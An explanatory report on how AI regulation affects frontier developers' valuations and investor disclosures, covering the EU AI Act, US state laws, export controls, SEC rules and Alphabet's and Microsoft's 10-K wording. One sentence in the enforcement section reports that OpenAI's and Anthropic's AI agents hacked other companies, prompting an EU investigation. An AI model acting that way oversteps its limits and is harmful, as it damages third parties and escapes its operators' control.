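# Regulatory risk in frontier AI valuations and investor disclosures

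## What makes AI regulation a risk to a company's value?

Regulatory risk is the chance that new, changed or newly enforced rules alter a company's future cash flows. Banks and drug makers have long faced it, but it is newer for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In September 2025 California's governor signed what the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The EU began enforcing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

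Companies describe regulatory risk in investor filings, investors price it when they trade shares, and companies lobby for or against the rules. These responses are separate but easily confused. A long warning in a filing does not show that investors have marked down the shares, and a fall in the share price does not show that the company has fought the rule.

### The value of a company

A company is worth the cash that it will earn for its owners in the future, with two adjustments. Nobody knows the amounts in advance, so investors work with expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. And a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, so they discount later amounts:

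V = E[C₁]/(1 + r) + E[C₂]/(1 + r)² + E[C₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

V is the value today, E[Cₜ] is the expected cash flow in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk. If cash flow grows forever at a constant rate g below r, the sum simplifies to V = E[C₁]/(r − g).

A rule can therefore change a company's value by changing the expected cash flows or by changing r. A company that expects $1 billion in cash flow next year, with r at 10% and g at 3%, is worth about $14.3 billion. A rule that reduces every year's cash flow by 2% reduces that value by 2%. If the rule instead worries investors enough to raise r by half a percentage point, the value falls by 6.7%. With growth of 7% rather than 3%, the same rise in r lowers the value by 14.3%. A company whose profits lie mostly in later years, as a young AI developer's do, is very sensitive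 to the discount rate.

### What rules do to cash flows

Fines are often the smallest part of the risk, though they get the most attention. A fine is a single payment, and for a company worth ten times its yearly turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover costs 0.3% of its value. Compliance costs recur every year, but for a large developer they are mostly the salaries of lawyers and safety staff.

Delay can cost developers more. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn developers' customers that the same 30 days could delay their access to new capabilities. If customers wait, the developer loses only a month's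 interest on their payments. But if a competitor's model is on sale in the meantime, some customers will not wait, and a model that would have led the field for a year loses a month of that lead.

Losing a market is worse still, because the company also loses every later year's cash flow from it. Liability is the hardest risk to forecast, because damages in a lawsuit depend on the harm done and no schedule of penalties limits them. New York's frontier AI law, for example, doesn't let private citizens sue under it, but it leaves in place any duties developers have under other laws.

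Rules can also raise a company's value. The legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of that law, note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, while other developers give less consistent information. A duty to publish therefore costs the major developers little and the others more. Some compliance costs are also about the same for small and big companies, which favours big companies unless lawmakers exempt small ones. And if a law makes banks or hospitals more willing to trust AI products, every developer may sell more. A given rule could therefore raise or lower a particular company's value, even where the company's filing mentions only the harm.

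### Which risks raise the discount rate

Investors demand extra return only for risk they cannot get rid of. Suppose a regulator may fine one AI developer. An investor who owns only that developer's shares could lose a lot. A fund with shares in five hundred companies would lose little, and may even gain if customers move to a competitor it also owns. Economists call this diversifiable risk. Large funds can shed it at almost no cost, so they bid up the shares until the expected return includes no reward for bearing it.

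Systematic risk is the part that remains however widely an investor spreads the money, because it moves with the market as a whole. The standard textbook account, the capital asset pricing model, puts the discount rate like this:

r = r_f + β × (E[r_m] − r_f)

Here r_f is the return on safe government debt, E[r_m] is the expected return on the whole stock market, and β measures how strongly the company's shares move with that market. The second term is the risk premium, the extra expected return investors demand for risk they cannot diversify away.

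Diversifiable risk still lowers a company's value. A 10% chance of a rule that would destroy a fifth of that value lowers the price by 2%, however many other shares the buyers hold. That loss belongs in the expected cash flows. Systematic risk also raises the discount rate, r, which lowers the value further. An analyst who cuts the forecasts to allow for a possible ban and then adds a percentage point to the discount rate "for regulation" counts the same risk twice, unless the ban would also come with a fall in the wider market.

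Most AI law so far seems to create risks that investors can diversify away, such as a penalty for one developer or the recall of one model in one region. A general halt to frontier training would be harder to diversify away because it would hit developers, chip makers, cloud companies and data centre builders together, and several of these are among the largest companies on the US stock market. The risk premium also depends on when governments clamp down. If they do so after an accident that has already sunk share prices, the losses come when investors can least afford them, and the premium rises. If they act during a boom because voters think AI companies have grown too rich and powerful, the losses come in good times, and the premium could be close to zero or even negative. Theory does not settle which case is more likely.

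### Who is exposed

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed groups for which AI is one business among several. If a government took one of their models off the market, they would still sell advertising or software. But those other businesses can increase the fines they face, because the EU's ceiling is based on total worldwide turnover, which can include revenue unrelated to AI. A group with €300 billion of turnover, €5 billion of it from models, would face a ceiling of €9 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

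Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Laws about models affect Nvidia only by changing its customers' demand for chips, but export controls affect it directly because they let the US government decide which foreign customers may buy.

Anthropic and OpenAI are specialised developers that sell little besides AI models and services built on them, so losing one leading model can take away a large part of their sales. Both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical set of warnings to investors, named the law firms working on each listing in September, and Anthropic filed publicly in October. Until the shares trade, many of the owners are founders, employees and funds with large stakes that they cannot easily sell. Because they cannot spread their money across many investments, even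 a diversifiable risk hurts them, and they have reason to ask for a lower price or for protection in the contract.

### The main rules

Five sets of rules matter most for these companies. Two of them are state laws, which put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

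| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Document models, keep a copyright policy, summarise training content; control systemic risks of the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes: the Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force; Commission enforcing since 2 August 2026 |
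| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Narrow: no developing or operating in New York without a current statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
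| US export controls | Obtain a licence before exporting controlled chips or technology | Civil: $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Criminal: $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | Yes: the Commerce Department may require a licence and refuse it | In force |
| Federal pre-release access framework | Voluntary: give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models | None | None; the order disclaims mandatory licensing | Final since August 2026; text not public |

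The EU has the heaviest combination of fines and power over releases. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company withdraw a model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as amended to July 2026, lists failure to comply with a requested measure among the grounds for fining a company, so one that refuses to withdraw a model risks a fine of 3% of its turnover.

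The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers disagree about how far the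 Act reaches.

The legal maximum may overstate what a company will actually pay. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Article 101 requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to hear the company before imposing one. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

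The EU amended the Act in 2026, so older summaries give wrong dates. The amending law, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The law did not postpone the rules for developers of general-purpose models. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban matters to any company with an image generator because the Act as passed in 2024 sets a higher maximum fine for forbidden practices, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

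The American state laws look mild beside this. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that only California's Attorney General can recover the SB 53 penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York's legislature first set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still generally requires faster reporting of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, though California's limit drops to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in the value of equity does not count towards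 that sum.

Export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Their licensing requirements matter more to a company's value than their penalties, because a company that obeys the law can still be refused a licence and lose the sale. Officials can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

The fifth set of rules is the oddest for an investor to value. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Those partners get the model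 before the general public, so ordinary customers could wait more than a month. The tests are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On paper, developers can refuse access without penalty, but outsiders have little information about whether that holds in practice.

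The federal government may also remove some of the state rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the draft bill is not law.

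A federal law would not necessarily be lighter, either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier provisions in the draft Great American AI Act closely track those of California and New York. State penalties are so low that relief from them would add little to a large developer's value. A federal override would be worth more if it prevented stricter state laws like SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

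## What must companies tell investors about regulation, and how informative is it?

A US-listed company must tell investors about an AI rule only if a specific disclosure requirement covers it or if omitting it would make the company's other statements misleading. It has no general duty to disclose everything that could move its share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets out the main requirements in Regulation S-K. Companies respond to them in their annual report to the SEC, the 10-K, and update some answers in their quarterly report, the 10-Q. The SEC has written no disclosure requirements specifically for AI (Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington, *Market Trends 2025/26*, 2026), so AI law falls under the same requirements as any other business risk.

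### Where AI law appears in a filing

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe, each under its own heading, the material "risk factors" that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires companies to put any they include at the end of the section. It doesn't require a probability or an amount, so a company can comply by saying only that harm "may" or "could" occur. In each 10-Q, the company then reports only material changes to its risk factors.

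Item 103 covers legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government authority is contemplating. Companies can leave out routine litigation and claims for damages worth no more than 10% of their current assets, which are mainly cash, short-term investments and unpaid customer bills. A company with $150 billion in current assets could therefore leave out claims of up to $15 billion. Federal judges in New York have held that a government investigation alone is not a pending proceeding, so an inquiry like the AI Office's may stay out of this part of the filing until officials signal that they intend to bring a case. Some of the AI disputes disclosed there have little to do with AI law. For example, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) points to recent 10-K entries about what AI products can do and what companies have claimed for them.

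Item 303 governs the part of the report in which managers explain the company's results. They must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. In its 2010 guidance on climate change, the SEC explained how this applies to a bill that has not passed. Managers can leave the bill out if they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to become law. Otherwise, they must assume that it will pass and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

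Accounting standards require a company to record a loss from a legal dispute in its accounts if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must disclose an estimate or a range, or state that it can't make one.

A bill to license AI models could therefore appear first as a risk factor, then in management's discussion once the bill looked likely to pass. It could appear in the legal proceedings and the accounts only after a regulator accused the company of breaking the law. Each step requires managers to know more and commit themselves to more.

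### What counts as material

What companies must disclose about regulation depends on what is "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, cited the case when he opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In March he applied the same test to AI, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

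New laws are uncertain, and for uncertain events the Supreme Court added a second step in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which is to weigh the probability of the event against its size. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $1 million penalty under California's frontier AI law would cost a millionth of its value, which few investors would notice. A 2% chance of losing a market that supplies a quarter of its value is an expected loss of $5 billion, and many investors would want to know about that even though it will probably never happen.

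The Court set no threshold, so lawyers have to guess how a judge will see the matter years later, probably after the share price has fallen.

### Silence, half-truths and share offerings

Most investor lawsuits over 10-Ks and 10-Qs rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Investors must show that the company misled them about a material fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. In 2024, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that leaving out something Item 303 requires does not by itself allow investors to sue under Rule 10b-5. They must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still bring a case over the omission itself. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and in 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would bar most ships from burning it from 2020. Macquarie did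 not discuss the rule in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers had given up storage contracts, and its shares fell by about 41%.

Companies still have two reasons to warn investors about new rules. First, most companies discuss their prospects, and an optimistic forecast can be misleading if it omits a rule that could keep the company from meeting it. Second, under a 1995 law, investors can't sue over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue forecast, if the company labels it as one and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the forecast was false. This safe harbor does not cover statements about the present or past, or statements made in a company's first sale of shares to the public.

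Before that first sale, the company files an S-1, a registration statement that contains the prospectus for buyers. If the S-1 contains a material error or omits something the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving intent to deceive, and usually without proving that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. A specialised developer preparing to list, like Anthropic, therefore writes its warnings under much stricter liability than Microsoft does in a 10-K. If its list of regulatory risks is longer, some of the extra length probably reflects the liability rules rather than greater risk.

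### Why lawyers warn about everything

When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, Atkins, then a commissioner, and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", he recalled in a February 2026 speech (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten risk-factor sections by requiring a summary from any company that ran past 15 pages. Many companies kept the long version and added a summary on top. The average section among large US companies in the S&P 500 grew from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to a report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California cited in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026).

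Incentives explain most of this. A company can be sued for omitting a warning, but an unnecessary one only adds a few lines of text, since investors don't sue over a danger that never materialised. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors work "like a free insurance policy". Lawyers also copy from other companies' filings, so new warnings spread quickly. The Californian pension fund CalPERS, which opposes weaker rules, agreed with companies that boilerplate written out of fear of litigation doesn't help investors.

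### When a warning is itself misleading

The insurance has a gap. A company that warns of something as a possibility may mislead its investors if that thing has already happened.

In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to the investors who later sued, Google's lawyers and policy staff warned senior executives that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent, had already told investors that such flaws could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports (10-Qs) it reported no material changes to its risk factors. The press revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the investors' case go ahead because a reasonable investor could have read the warnings to mean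 that no such flaw had been found. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The Ninth Circuit went further in 2023 in a case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned in its 10-K for 2016 that outsiders could gain improper access to users' data or misuse it, though it had known since 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that when it filed the report, the misuse hadn't yet caused the business harm it warned about, but the court let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it two weeks later without deciding the question, which left the ruling in place.

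Both rulings came before any trial, so neither court found that the company had deceived anyone. Judges elsewhere have been more sympathetic to companies. In 2015, in a case against the restaurant group Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future from which investors learn nothing about the present. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, has asked the SEC to write that view into Regulation S-K, according to Bloomberg Government.

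Investors can't use a warning to judge a company if the company writes the same sentence before and after the event. Facebook's argument still has some logic, because "our products could be hacked" does not literally mean "our products have never been hacked". Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, though, a company already under investigation takes a legal risk if it writes only that regulators "could" investigate it. Investors can therefore learn from verb tenses in disclosures about AI law, since a company that changes "could" to "have" is admitting a fact that it had a legal reason to disclose.

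### The SEC's plans

The SEC has declined to ask companies for more information about AI. On 4 December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee considered recommending that companies define what they mean by AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), Chairman Atkins replied that existing rules already require companies to report material AI matters. He has also argued that a disclosure checklist cannot replace judging what is material.

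He would rather cut the generic warnings, and in the February speech he suggested two ways to do it. Under the first, the SEC or the company would publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as "impacts from U.S. legislative and regulatory developments", and the company would add only the risks specific to it. Under the second, companies would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies.

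Either change would remove much of what companies now write about AI law. That could help readers, because a company that still discussed the EU AI Act would be showing that the Act mattered to it in particular. But it could also let the most exposed companies leave the risk out. Nearly every large company uses AI, so a developer that depends on selling frontier models might argue that it had no duty to mention a well-publicised AI law because the law affects most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told the SEC that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do.

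By early December 2026 the SEC had proposed new rules on executive pay but apparently no new version of Item 105. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* describes another proposal, which would let companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, in place of 10-Qs. The form would include material changes to risk factors, so a company that used it would update its warnings, including those about regulation, twice a year instead of four times. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 and restored them on 1 July. A company that reported only at mid-year and year-end might not mention such an episode in its regular reports until it was over.

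### How many companies now warn about AI

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University (2025) counted the warnings in more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024. They searched the text for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" and sorted the matches by section of the filing. Of the 385 matches they checked by hand, only two were unrelated to AI.

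The share of the companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Many companies were evidently warning about a technology they did not consider central to their business.

Two of the researchers then read the AI sentences in 50 of the 2024 filings and labelled each by the kind of risk it described. The filings came from 20 companies chosen at random, 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but left it out of their business description, and the ten largest listed US technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risk, 11 on competition and two on reputation. The random group averaged eight on legal risk. The legal label also covered copyright disputes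 and ordinary liability, so not all 17 sentences were about AI law.

Much of the wording was boilerplate in all three groups, though the researchers did not measure how much. The largest technology companies tended to blame third parties for possible harms and seldom acknowledged their own part in building the systems.

None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. California and New York wrote their frontier laws to deal with those capabilities, and an accident involving one is among the more likely causes of a much stricter law. Investors who read these filings would have learned that compliance might be costly, but they would have learned very little about what could make governments tighten the rules.

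Companies have kept adding warnings since. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. However, most 10-Ks filed in 2025 describe 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about reporting year 2025. Deloitte's *Disclosure Trends From the 2025 Reporting Season* is better evidence because it covers reports that Fortune 500 companies filed up to 2 March 2026. Deloitte saw more companies addressing concrete legal matters, such as the cost of complying with the EU AI Act and the risk of penalties, but did not publish a count.

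Counts of regulatory warnings vary widely with the method. The Conference Board's *New Study* (2025), an earlier count that ran to August 2025, found that only 41 S&P 500 companies cited evolving AI regulation and 12 cited compliance and enforcement, while 38% cited reputation. The Maastricht researchers, by contrast, found that legal risk was the most widely disclosed kind. A sentence about a fine and the resulting bad publicity could be classified as either legal or reputational risk, so the ranking may depend as much on how researchers classify disclosures as on what companies disclose.

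The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that cite the EU AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times. This is weak evidence for the article's claim that the Act is becoming a global standard. The Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, so a foreign company may cite it simply because it sells there. The article also doesn't give the number of companies that cite the Act, so "nearly half" could describe a small group.

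### Do the warnings tell investors anything?

Investors learn less from a company's risk warning when companies that aren't seriously exposed give the same warning. Suppose that one company in ten is seriously exposed to AI law, and that all of the exposed companies warn about it. If only 5% of the others also warn, a company that warns has a 69% chance of being exposed. If 80% of the others warn, the chance drops to 12%, barely above the 10% an investor would assume without reading any disclosures. About 15% of all companies warn in the first case and 82% in the second, which is roughly how the share of S&P 500 companies giving warnings changed between 2023 and 2025.

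Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Researchers found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. But the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn whether or not they were especially exposed (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*).

Allmendinger and colleagues ran a comparable test for AI. For 1,901 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm, they examined what the companies involved had told investors before and after, using filings up to September 2026. Language models did most of the classification, and the researchers checked samples by hand. In 45% of the incidents, at least one company involved had already disclosed that kind of risk.

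To test whether these matches were due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the kinds of harm among each company's incidents in a given year. If warnings had no connection to what went wrong, the real matches would look like the shuffled ones. For technical failures, companies had warned in advance of 62% of the real incidents, against 54% after shuffling. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, they had warned of 1%, against 29% after shuffling. The warnings therefore follow a pattern in which companies disclose the kinds of harm that can cost them money and leave out those that mostly hurt other people. Regulation can change that, because investors have reason to care about a harm once a government can fine the company for it.

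Companies seldom made their warnings more specific after an incident. In 845 cases, the company had warned of the risk beforehand and disclosed it again afterwards. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and edited it without adding anything about the risk in another 44%. In fewer than 3%, it revised the passage to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Companies also had incidents involving risks they hadn't warned about. Amazon had a matching warning in force in only 8 of 150 cases where its AI systems were involved in an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in so large a company. Their sample leaves out OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

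Risk disclosures are more useful to investors when their wording is specific. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how much of each risk section consisted of names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to 10-Ks with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risk. The wording itself may not have caused the stronger price reactions, since companies with more important news may also have more details to report, but specific wording is a useful sign for investors either way.

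UK-listed companies still rarely describe AI risks in specific terms. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 of their annual reports. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what they called substantive disclosure, meaning a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their examples concern AI law. A statement that AI regulation may affect a company's compliance obligations gets a middling score, while a report of spending £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a given date gets the top score. The 4.3% figure is uncertain because the line between the two grades is a matter of judgement, and the model's detailed risk labels often differed from a human reader's.

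Changes in wording are informative too. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier filings. Most companies made few changes, but shares in those that changed their text substantially did worse in the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Shorting the companies that changed them and buying those that didn't earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with earlier ones. These returns may have shrunk since, because software can now compare two filings in seconds.

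That result should be applied cautiously to AI law, because so many companies changed their text at the same time. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies began disclosing several kinds of AI risk together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests they were responding to a common shock rather than to news about their own businesses. When hundreds of companies add the EU AI Act to their 10-Ks in the same season, investors learn little about any one of them. A company reveals more about itself when it adds a paragraph its competitors don't have or deletes one they keep.

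Tariffs are an example of how disclosure changes when a government measure starts to cost companies money. After President Trump imposed new tariffs in 2025, the number of Fortune 500 companies discussing tariffs in the section where managers explain their results nearly doubled, according to Deloitte. Many gave figures for the effect, and the SEC's staff encouraged them to. Such figures are harder to copy from a competitor than warnings are, and investors can check them against the next year's accounts.

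## What do Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia say about AI law?

Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all warn investors about the EU AI Act, but none estimates what it could cost. Their other warnings differ more. Alphabet names the most AI laws, Microsoft warns that governments could cut off access to advanced models, and Nvidia writes mostly about export controls, which have already cost it money. Some of the difference is due to timing. Alphabet filed its latest 10-K in February 2026 and Microsoft filed in July. Between those dates, the White House issued its order on early access to models and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

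### Alphabet lists the laws

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists laws that could harm the business. AI law comes second, after competition law, and takes up about 240 words. Alphabet says that AI laws could lead to fines or other action by regulators. Its first example is the EU AI Act, which has transparency, safety and copyright requirements for general-purpose models. It then names Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam as countries that have passed AI rules or are considering them.

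Alphabet says that US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and it names the frontier AI laws of California and New York. It adds that the White House, by contrast, has an executive order that prioritises deregulation and an action plan to speed up American innovation.

A year earlier, Alphabet used about as many words to describe a different situation. It had no state frontier laws to name, so it wrote only that some states "may move to regulate AI model development and deployment", which two states later did. It gave more space to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set up federal monitoring of how companies develop certain large models, and told investors it was uncertain whether the order would continue to apply. President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about two weeks before Alphabet filed.

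The newer passage is also slightly out of date. Alphabet repeats that the AI Act will generally apply in full after two years, although the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Alphabet also omits the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which matters more for the California and New York laws than the two White House documents it cites.

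An investor who follows the news would learn little about the laws from this passage, and even less about Alphabet. The company doesn't say which Google models the laws cover, what compliance costs, or whether it has changed or delayed a product because of them. A competitor could use the passage in its own 10-K with almost no changes. The passage would score well on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure of specific wording, but all of its details were already public.

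Smaller changes elsewhere in the report relate more directly to Google's own business. Alphabet's list of privacy laws now includes laws that limit the use of data for AI training. Under copyright, Alphabet added that litigants are challenging the scope of the "text and data mining exception" in EU courts, which it says could harm some parts of its business. This exception lets companies copy protected works for automated analysis, and AI developers rely on it to train models. Unlike the possible fines, these court cases already exist, and they concern the material Google uses to build its Gemini models.

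Alphabet also moved its warning about harm from AI products to the top of its industry risks, ahead of a warning about phones and other devices. It added the protection of minors to the issues those products may raise. The new position is a weak signal, since the SEC doesn't require companies to rank their risks.

Alphabet is more definite about regulation in general than about AI law. It says that new or changing laws "have resulted in" less useful products, altered business models and substantial costs, but this statement covers laws on competition, privacy, copyright, content moderation and consumer protection as well as AI. For AI laws specifically, Alphabet says only that they "could" result in penalties. Readers can't tell whether AI law has contributed to the costs so far.

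### Microsoft adds a warning about access to models

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2026 has a shorter passage on AI law, about 100 words long. The only AI law it names there is the EU AI Act, which Microsoft says may increase its costs or affect how it provides and runs AI models in Europe. It doesn't name the California or New York laws, and mentions "frontier model safety" only in a list of areas that governments regulate.

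The passage also contains a new warning that governments may restrict the development, deployment or availability of advanced AI models, or access to them across borders, on grounds of safety, cybersecurity or national security. Microsoft adds that they may apply laws to AI models in ways it cannot anticipate. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2025 had the same sentence about the EU AI Act, but its AI-law passage did not mention such restrictions.

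The new wording closely fits what happened to Anthropic in June 2026, a few weeks before Microsoft filed. Microsoft does not mention that episode or explain the change, and says only that governments "may" impose restrictions, although one had just done so. Using "may" is probably legally safe, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings against Alphabet and Facebook concerned things that had already happened to the company giving the warning. But Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's, through its Azure cloud service, so an order against one of those developers can also interrupt Microsoft's sales.

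This warning bears more on company value than any other change in these reports. Losing a leading model, or foreign customers' access to it, could remove a large share of Microsoft's AI revenue, whereas higher compliance costs would take a small share. It is too early to tell whether Microsoft is unusually exposed or was just the first of these companies to file a 10-K after June. Alphabet's next 10-K, due in early 2027, will allow a fairer comparison.

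Microsoft also now says that some of its AI risks have materialised. In 2025 it described what might follow "if" its AI products had unintended consequences or conflicted with its own policies on responsible AI. In 2026 it said that it had experienced such cases and expected more. It gave no examples, and still described the regulatory action that might follow from them as a possibility.

The passage on trade changed in the same way. In 2025 Microsoft said that tariffs and shifting export controls on AI "could" increase its operating costs, and it now says they have. The sentence groups AI export controls with tariffs and disagreements between governments over sanctions, so readers can't tell how much the AI rules contributed.

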